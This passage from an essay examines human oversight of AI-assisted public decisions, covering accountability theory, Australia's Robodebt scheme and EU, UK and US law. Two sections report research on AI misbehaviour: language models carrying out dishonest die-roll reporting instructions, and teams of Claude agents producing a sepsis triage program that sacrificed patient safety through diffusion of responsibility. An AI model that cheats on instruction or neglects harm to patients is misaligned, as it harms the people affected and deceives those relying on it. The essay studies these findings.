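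An organisation can check whom overrides benefit by comparing people with similar scores. For each group, it can look at how often staff depart from the AI's advice and whether they do so in the person's favour. In the bail example, this comparison would show that judges rejected lenient advice only for Black defendants. A difference between groups would be a reason to read the case files rather than proof of bias, since two people with the same score can have very different cases.

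Information helps when it is relevant to the decision and the AI lacks it. The child protection staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the scores left out. In the shortlisting experiment, the candidates were equally qualified, so the participants had nothing useful to add, but they could see names that signalled race. Removing such details is sensible, but recruiters at Jobindex still contacted women less often even though they couldn't see anyone's gender. Work histories, job titles and past patterns of contact can differ between men and women.

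People also need to see the results of their own decisions, because someone handling one case at a time can't see a bias that appears only in totals. EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision makers data on their performance and possible biases. Daish and colleagues suggest that an AI could track each person's decisions and alert them to unjust trends, but neither source tested the idea. On a wicked problem, the organisation would also have to decide which gap between groups the alerts should report, since staff who close a gap in investigation rates may widen one in missed cases.

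## Who answers when a hybrid decision goes wrong?

When an organisation's decisions harm people, whether through error or bias, someone should have to answer for it. Suppose a hotline screener sees a low risk score and dismisses a call about a child, and a month later a parent badly injures the child. The screener dismissed the call, but the agency's leaders chose the score cut-offs, a manager set the screener's workload and a developer built the model that produced the score.

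Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain their conduct to the forum, which can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

In the hotline case, the actor could be the screener, the leaders or the developer. The model influenced the decision, but it can't be the actor. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but nobody can discipline it or make it pay compensation. An agency can withdraw the software, but doing so mainly affects the people who built it or rely on it.

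The forum might be a supervisor, a court, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee. Any of these will struggle to get a full explanation, because the screener can report what the caller said but may not know why the score was low, and the developer who can describe the model knows nothing about the call.

The forum needs a standard to judge by. If people disagree about how much risk justifies investigating a family, the forum has to take a side or judge only how carefully the screener decided. Consequences can include compensation and changes to the system as well as penalties. A forum that can only punish individuals may leave a badly chosen cut-off in place.

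Accountability in this sense differs from moral responsibility. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a junior official's mistake, and a developer who knowingly sells a faulty model is morally responsible for the harm even if no forum ever questions them about it.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone for things they had no way of knowing, and every individual can escape blame if it falls on the whole organisation. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, and he did not accept the involvement of others as an excuse. A hybrid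 system adds contributors outside the organisation, such as the supplier's developers and the people who recorded the training data.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A system that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operator could have predicted. If it then causes harm, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. This differs from the problem of many hands, where several people may each deserve some blame but it is hard to work out how much.

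Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that this view of responsibility is too narrow. Holding people responsible can mean blaming them, but it can also mean asking them for reasons or expecting them to make amends and do better. Someone can usually meet these demands even when a machine has behaved unexpectedly.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that AI creates real gaps in responsibility, but that better design can narrow them. The first gap is that nobody may deserve blame for a harm. The second is that people may be unable to explain to each other what they did with a machine's help, and the third is that officials may be unable to explain it to the public. The fourth is that the people who build and use a system may not see preventing harm as their job. Santoni de Sio and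 Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement, including the organisation, to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. They also think at least one person should understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it.

Much of this dispute depends on what people have to answer for. A hospital can predict that its AI will misread some scans, but not which ones. It can therefore answer for choosing the system, testing it and repairing the damage, even if nobody deserves blame for a particular error. That would give a forum most of what it needs. It may not satisfy a patient's family, who may want someone to be at fault even when everyone was careful.

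### Where the blame lands

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can be unfairly blamed for its failure when they had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because they can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

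Human oversight can easily create a moral crumple zone. An agency can give a screener formal power to override a score but too little time to use it, then reprimand the screener when a bad decision comes to light. But the person blamed is sometimes partly at fault. After a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against the company but charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator had not been watching the road, though Uber had designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse.

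In *Artificial intelligence and rationalized unaccountability* (2022), Mikko Vesa and Janne Tienari argue that AI can help elites escape accountability, because a program's decision looks rational and seems to belong to nobody. For example, a manager who chose both the program and its goal can present redundancies as something the data required. Their essay and Elish's case studies explain how blame can shift, but don't measure how often it does.

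These claims partly conflict. If Matthias is right, nobody deserves blame for some harms, so anyone blamed for them is a scapegoat. If Tigard is right, someone can nearly always answer, but a forum determined to find someone may settle for the employee nearest the machine. Elish expects blame to fall on a person, while Vesa and Tienari expect people to blame the machine. Both can happen in one organisation, since managers can blame the machine when defending a policy and an employee's carelessness when a single case goes wrong.

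### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these ideas because so much evidence about it is public. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the federal government used an automated process to claim back welfare payments. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

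Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. Entitlement to these payments depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services compared these totals with what people had declared and asked them to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the total, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights in that period. Wherever the average exceeded what a person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.

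Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully declaring no income. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$500 of that to every fortnight, including the 13 when the student earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rate), the student appears to owe A$175 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,275. A 10% penalty, which the scheme often added, brings the bill to about A$2,500.

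The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but employees used to investigate discrepancies before it claimed any money. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply pay details.

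Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers what recipients had earned and instead expected recipients to prove it themselves, for periods up to five years earlier. Its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would reply online. It planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17.

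In a 2015 trial, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected the system to average most people's income by default. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

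### What officials knew

Lawyers warned about averaging before the scheme began, and officials received further warnings for almost five years. The Commission's overview describes the main warnings.

| | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. | Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the law would need to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. |
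| December 2016 and January 2017 | The media and welfare groups reported wrong debts and people in despair. | Ministers defended the scheme and insisted that the system had not changed. |
| Several years | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. | The department corrected those cases, did not appeal and went on averaging. |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible. | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. |
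| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging had no legal basis in a case before the Federal Court. | The department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case, and sought the Solicitor-General's advice. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. | The government settled a second court case and in November stopped raising debts on averages alone. |

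The Ombudsman could have ended the scheme's troubles much earlier. During the 2017 investigation, the Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but it did not include the 2014 warning. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied.

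The Ombudsman, Glenn, chose not to question Robodebt's legality. Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the help available, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. That qualification left out the main problem, which was that the department lacked the information it needed. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

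### What followed

In 2020, the government agreed to refund about A$746 million and write off the debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", and that officials had been dishonest and colluded to hide its lack of legal foundation. Its 57 recommendations included opening the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts and allowing the public service commissioner to investigate former agency heads.

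The government accepted 56 of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm. An earlier article by Carney, a former tribunal member, helped prompt the 2018 legal advice.

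The Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) identified the main issue as the NACC commissioner's actions after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six. The NACC began investigating in April 2025, without that commissioner.

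The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reports that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It made no such finding against the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development as minister and later became prime minister.

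The NACC did not refer either official for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence. A criminal court could not use key admissions made during the investigation. A forum that can compel people to explain themselves may therefore learn more but have less power to punish them.

In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. The new settlement also covers a claim of misfeasance, meaning deliberate or reckless misuse of public office, and compensates some relatives of people whose deaths were connected to a debt. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expects to make fixed payments by March 2027 and, in mid-2028,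 to start paying people who chose individual assessment. SBS reported that many victims who had fought for compensation were still seeking accountability.

### Testing the theories against Robodebt

Robodebt had no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because officials had written its rules and the central one was a division that anyone could check by hand. The case therefore can't settle whether learning systems create such gaps, but it shows that victims can wait a decade for answers even when a system is completely predictable.

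Thompson's problem of many hands fits better. One department ran the scheme, another was in charge of social security policy, and ministers, lawyers and the Ombudsman all had a part in its survival. The confusion came partly from this complexity, but also from some people misleading others. The NACC looked at what each of the six had done and known, much as Thompson recommended, and reached different conclusions about them.

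Elish's moral crumple zone only partly describes this case. The department had removed the employees nearest to the decisions, so the blame fell on welfare recipients, who, unlike Elish's operators, had no role in running the system. They had to disprove their debts and were penalised as if they had failed to report income. Ministers denied that automation had changed anything and told the public that people owed the money, whereas Vesa and Tienari's argument would suggest that ministers would mainly blame the machine.

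Several forums existed throughout, but Bovens's definition helps to show what was missing. People could not understand how the department had calculated their debts because the notices did not explain it. The Ombudsman received misleading answers. The tribunal passed judgment but did not publish these decisions, which made them easier for the department to ignore. The government changed course only when it faced a ruling from the Federal Court.

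### Does having to answer improve decisions?

Experiments give some indication of whether officials would have decided better if they had expected to justify themselves, which Robodebt alone can't show. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought more carefully and self-critically if they learned before making up their minds that they would have to justify their judgment. It also mattered that the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask and held views that people couldn't guess. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to say it, and those who had already committed themselves looked for arguments in their own defence.

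The effect also depended on what people had to justify. Those who answered for how they decided generally weighed the evidence better than those who answered only for the results. In experiments on failing investments, people who answered for results were more inclined to put in more money to prove their earlier choice right. But more thought did not always help, because accountable people sometimes also gave weight to irrelevant details.

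Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed, in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they had to answer for other things, such as response speed. An agency that holds staff accountable for clearing cases quickly should therefore not expect this to make them check the AI more carefully.

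### Delegating dishonesty

People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the basic task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting them. The share fell to between 12% and 16% when they only had to set the machine a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. A vague goal let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves or explicitly instructing the machine to lie.

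In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They were not consistently more willing to ask a model to cheat than to ask a person. But the models usually carried out fully dishonest instructions, while people usually refused. Explicitly forbidding that kind of cheating made the models cheat less, but seldom stopped them altogether. Newer models may refuse more often.

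The stakes in these studies were small and nobody had to justify themselves afterwards, so the results don't show how accountability would change people's behaviour. They still suggest that investigators should ask who set an AI system's goal and how they worded it, as well as who approved its output. A manager who tells an AI agent to "maximise recoveries" could have foreseen a false debt, even if they never asked for one.

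### Teams of AI agents

Organisations can also give work to teams of AI agents, where one agent may leave a problem for another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

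The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost $1,445 a patient on average. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. But in a news recommender task that traded misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

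The researchers had an AI model search the agents' transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

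The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and for one coder to become safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with ordinary teams. A safety lead alone raised it by about 26 points, but less consistently across models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having coders review each other's work or report concerns to the manager.

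Nobody asked the agents to justify themselves afterwards, so the experiment tested only one part of accountability, the effect of assigning a duty. Srinivasan and colleagues also used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target, and people facing a wicked problem might dispute that balance. Still, shared responsibility failed in the experiment, which supports Thompson's doubts about blaming everyone collectively. If an organisation appoints an AI agent as safety lead, a person still has to answer for what that agent misses.

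### Answering for the process or the outcome

Holding people accountable only for outcomes works poorly for wicked problems because good decisions can turn out badly. Suppose a screener dismisses 1,000 calls, each about a child with a one-in-1,000 chance of coming to serious harm. Even if the screener was right to dismiss every call, there is a 63% chance that at least one child will come to serious harm, and a forum that judged the screener by that outcome would be punishing them for bad luck.

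Punishment would also be one-sided, because a child's death may lead to an inquiry but the investigation of an innocent family rarely does. Screeners who expect to answer only for deaths have a reason to investigate almost everyone, or to follow every high score so that they can blame the model later. People also disagree about which outcomes count.

A forum can instead judge the screener's reasons. This is compatible with Rittel and Webber's view of planners' liability, because a bad outcome can oblige an official to explain a decision even though it doesn't prove the decision was wrong.

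One objection is that accountability for process can turn into paperwork. Staff learn which boxes to tick, and an organisation that has followed every step can claim to have done nothing wrong. Robodebt supports this objection, because the Ombudsman examined and approved the system's written rules, which gave ministers a document to cite against their critics.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock, assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those accountable for the accuracy of their predictions did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning made people better at sharing useful knowledge, and accountability for both had some of the benefits of each. But forecasters learn whether they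 were right, and much of the advantage of being accountable for accuracy may depend on that.

An agency working on a wicked problem gets less of this feedback, but it usually gets some. It can use outcomes to decide which procedures to examine, without treating each bad result as someone's fault. The forum also needs to compare the paperwork with real cases. If the Ombudsman had checked a few hundred averaged debts against people's payslips, the fault in Robodebt would probably have been obvious in 2017.

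## What does the law require of the people involved?

Courts and regulators need a standard for judging the people who take part in a hybrid decision. The law could require that a person be present, that this person be competent to disagree with the AI's output, or that the organisation have evidence that its oversight catches mistakes. Lawmakers in Europe and Britain first required a person to be present and have moved towards requiring competence, but they have hardly begun to require evidence.

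### Decisions without a person

The oldest rules restrict decisions in which no person takes part. Rijo (2026) traces them in *Explaining automated decision-making* to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. An EU directive widened the restriction in 1995. The current version, in force since May 2018, is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

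Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble also gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

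Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an employee's review takes a machine's decision outside Article 22 only if the review is more than a token one and the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision. Advisers in the Polish job centres whose managers had banned changes would fail this test, even if they read every file. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the text of Article 22 doesn't mention competence.

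### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, so it can be unclear who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

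In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the credit bureau could refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it.

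Under the judgment, the more automation bias leads a lender's staff to rely on a score, the more likely it is that the bureau has made the decision in law, even if the lender issues it. But the court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between staff and the score is not enough on its own to show strong reliance. A court would also need to know what else the staff looked at and whether they could have decided differently.

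An earlier judgment, in case C-817/19, went further on competence. It concerned software that checks air passengers' records for possible criminals. Officials review each match, and the court required member states to give them "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support". Few of the rules discussed below require organisations to tell reviewers how to decide.

### What the AI Act asks for

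The GDPR's restriction no longer applies once a person plays a real part in a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers systems that only assist people, so it applies to far more hybrid decisions. Its main duties concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and judging whether someone can have a loan. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. It does not mention screening child protection calls, so a tool like Allegheny County's might not be covered.

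The Act also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies no matter how simple the program is.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell a high-risk system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An organisation can meet this modest demand with a warning on the screen, but a warning did not stop the European recruiters and bankers from following a discriminatory AI.

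Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it makes or helps to make a decision about them.

If a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance, the Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in policing and border control, where such systems are especially likely to be used.

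Most organisations do not have to comply yet. In 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the rules for the stand-alone systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

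The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment allowed more time without fixing the Act, which she thinks requires too much of high-risk systems. Other critics think it requires too little of the arrangements around the overseer. Both criticisms can be right, because a law can require extensive documentation without requiring much proof.

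### Does oversight under the AI Act serve fairness?

The Act mentions fairness five times in 144 pages and does not define it in the binding text. In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) nevertheless argue that oversight is meant to serve fairness in three ways.

Human oversight can prevent discrimination. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include equal treatment. An overseer who can reject an output can therefore reject a discriminatory one.

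Oversight also gives the law someone to hold liable, because the Act assigns duties to providers, deployers and the staff whom deployers appoint.

Finally, a person can respond to circumstances missing from the data. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of an employee who misses deadlines after a bereavement. A manager can make allowances, while a system that counts missed deadlines will rate the employee's performance as poor. They call this empathy, though the manager's knowledge of the situation matters as much as their feelings.

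Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. The provider decides most of the technical measures but knows little about where the system will be used. A company that sells the same hiring software to a hospital and a building firm can't foresee which applicants each will treat unfairly. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, but not to work out the oversight with the deployer before first use. A design choice can also limit the deployer's options. For example, if the software always displays its recommendation first, the deployer can't have staff judge the case before seeing the recommendation.

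The Act sets few rules for how the deployer should organise the work. It does not require that overseers have enough time, although lack of time is one of the likeliest causes of oversight becoming a formality. It treats explanations as a help to overseers and does not account for the evidence that they can increase trust in a faulty output. The appointed overseers, who have the least power of those involved, may then be blamed for arrangements they did not choose.

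The largest gap is that the Act does not expressly require anyone to measure how accurate people are when they use an AI system, although the provider must state how accurate the system itself is. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and describe the oversight measures in that assessment. The description can be complete and truthful even if the overseers would miss most errors.

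Regulators could interpret the text more broadly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a provider could probably not show this without testing the system on people. Corrêa and colleagues similarly argue that a deployer's freedom to organise oversight comes with a duty to identify and test the overseers' tasks. They hope that official guidelines and standards will fill the gaps. Most of the standards are still unfinished, so it is unclear whether they will require such tests.

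### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions without involving a person if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which a child protection agency can rarely avoid.

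Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision is based on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers may make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, stating that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

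The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their rules on automation do not apply to a decision if the process gives a person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it, even if the person never uses that opportunity.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, has tried to explain what meaningful involvement requires. Its draft guidance, which includes *What is ADM?* (2026), sets out three questions: whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

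Employers can easily misjudge whether a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, as the ICO's hiring example shows. Suppose software scores 500 applications and a manager reads the top 20. The manager may be meaningfully involved in the decisions about those 20 people, but the software alone has rejected the other 480. The ICO says the involvement must extend to every candidate, including those who score badly. Managers and psychologists helped design the scoring model, but that does not meet the requirement because they were not considering any particular applicant.

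The ICO found that employers often said their recruitment tools only supported decisions when people had no meaningful part in making them, according to a legal blog post, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The consultation on the ICO's draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision-making*), but the guidance was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

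Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a risk. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee's recommendations will not change the law unless the government acts on them.

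Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises the committee's view that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective opinion that the system's output has not simply shaped. This standard is hard to meet because reviewers tend to anchor on the output, so an organisation might have to hide it until the reviewer has formed an opinion. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time they have. He also argues that organisations should support claims of meaningful oversight with evidence.

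### State rules in the United States

American states differ in how much human involvement they require when AI is used in decisions. Virginia's HB 1642, passed in 2025, bars AI from making important criminal justice decisions without human involvement. A judge who glanced at an AI recommendation and adopted it would presumably meet that requirement. Under Kentucky's SB 4, from the same year, human review of public agencies' algorithms depends on the risk and the use. *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age*, a survey of such laws by the Social Science Research Council, treats both as examples of the most minimal requirement for human involvement.

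Part of California's privacy regulations covers technology that replaces human decision making, or comes close to it, in matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A business avoids these rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The state approved the regulations in September 2025, and businesses must comply with this part from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover only private businesses, so a county agency using a similar tool would not have to follow them.

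| | Must a person take part? | Must the person be competent? | Must anyone show that oversight works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Only according to guidelines | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, with training, authority and support | Not expressly |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Often only if the affected person asks | According to draft guidance | No |
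| UK intelligence services | An opportunity to intervene is enough | No | No |
| Virginia, HB 1642 | Yes | No | No |
| California's regulations | Only if the business wants to avoid the rules | Yes | No |

Training and authority are only means of catching errors, so a regulator that checks nothing else will approve oversight that fails to catch them. Lawmakers still have some reason to require only competence and authority, because a regulator can check a training record or a job description in an afternoon, while testing whether staff catch errors takes longer.

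### What an affected person can do

Someone who wants to challenge a decision must first know that a machine played a part in it. Under the GDPR, organisations must disclose that they take solely automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rijo notes that most people find out by using their right to see the data an organisation holds about them, which depends on their already suspecting something. The Joint Committee found that people in the UK are often unaware that AI affects them, and wants a duty to tell them.

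The next step is to obtain reasons. In case C-203/22, an Austrian customer had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which decides what the customer may see. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

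Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees the person affected at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. Article 22C of the UK GDPR contains similar rights, along with a right to information about the decision. UK police may withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person is meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision, so a suspect may never know there was a decision to contest.

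All of these rights apply only when a decision is solely automated. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a LOTI report for London's local councils, explains that human review before a decision may take it outside the special rules, while review afterwards is a safeguard those rules require. An organisation that adds a competent reviewer at the start may therefore no longer owe the affected person a review at the end, which creates an awkward incentive. LOTI notes that other laws often still require some review and transparency, especially from public bodies. But if the decision falls outside the special rules, the affected person loses the special right to contest it, even though the reviewer may have made the same mistake as the machine.

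Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap in the EU. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any system listed in Annex III, even if a person made the final choice. Someone affected by the decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they think harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Few people will be able to use this right before the rules for those systems apply in December 2027. The right covers only an explanation, so anyone who wants the decision changed must use other law, such as an administrative appeal or a discrimination claim.

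Some people who have a right to contest an automated decision may be unable to use it. The ICO warns that people in financial difficulty, people with certain disabilities and children may find it harder to understand or challenge such decisions. Public agencies make many of their most serious decisions about these groups.

Whether a reviewer can fix the problem also depends on what the person wants to contest. Suppose an agency investigates a father partly because its records attribute someone else's conviction to him. He can produce documents, and a reviewer can correct the file. Another father may accept every fact in the file but object that the agency treats poverty as a sign of danger. A reviewer who has to apply the agency's policy can listen to him and give reasons, but cannot change the policy.

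## Who should set the goals, and who can change them?

A reviewer can correct one family's file, but other people have already decided whether the agency should score families at all, what the score predicts, which kind of unfairness counts, and what result would make the agency stop scoring. On a wicked problem, people disagree about these choices more than about any single case, and each choice affects thousands of cases. Amsterdam made some of these choices with unusual care when it tried to build a fair tool for checking welfare applications.

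### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The applicant may also wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reports a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

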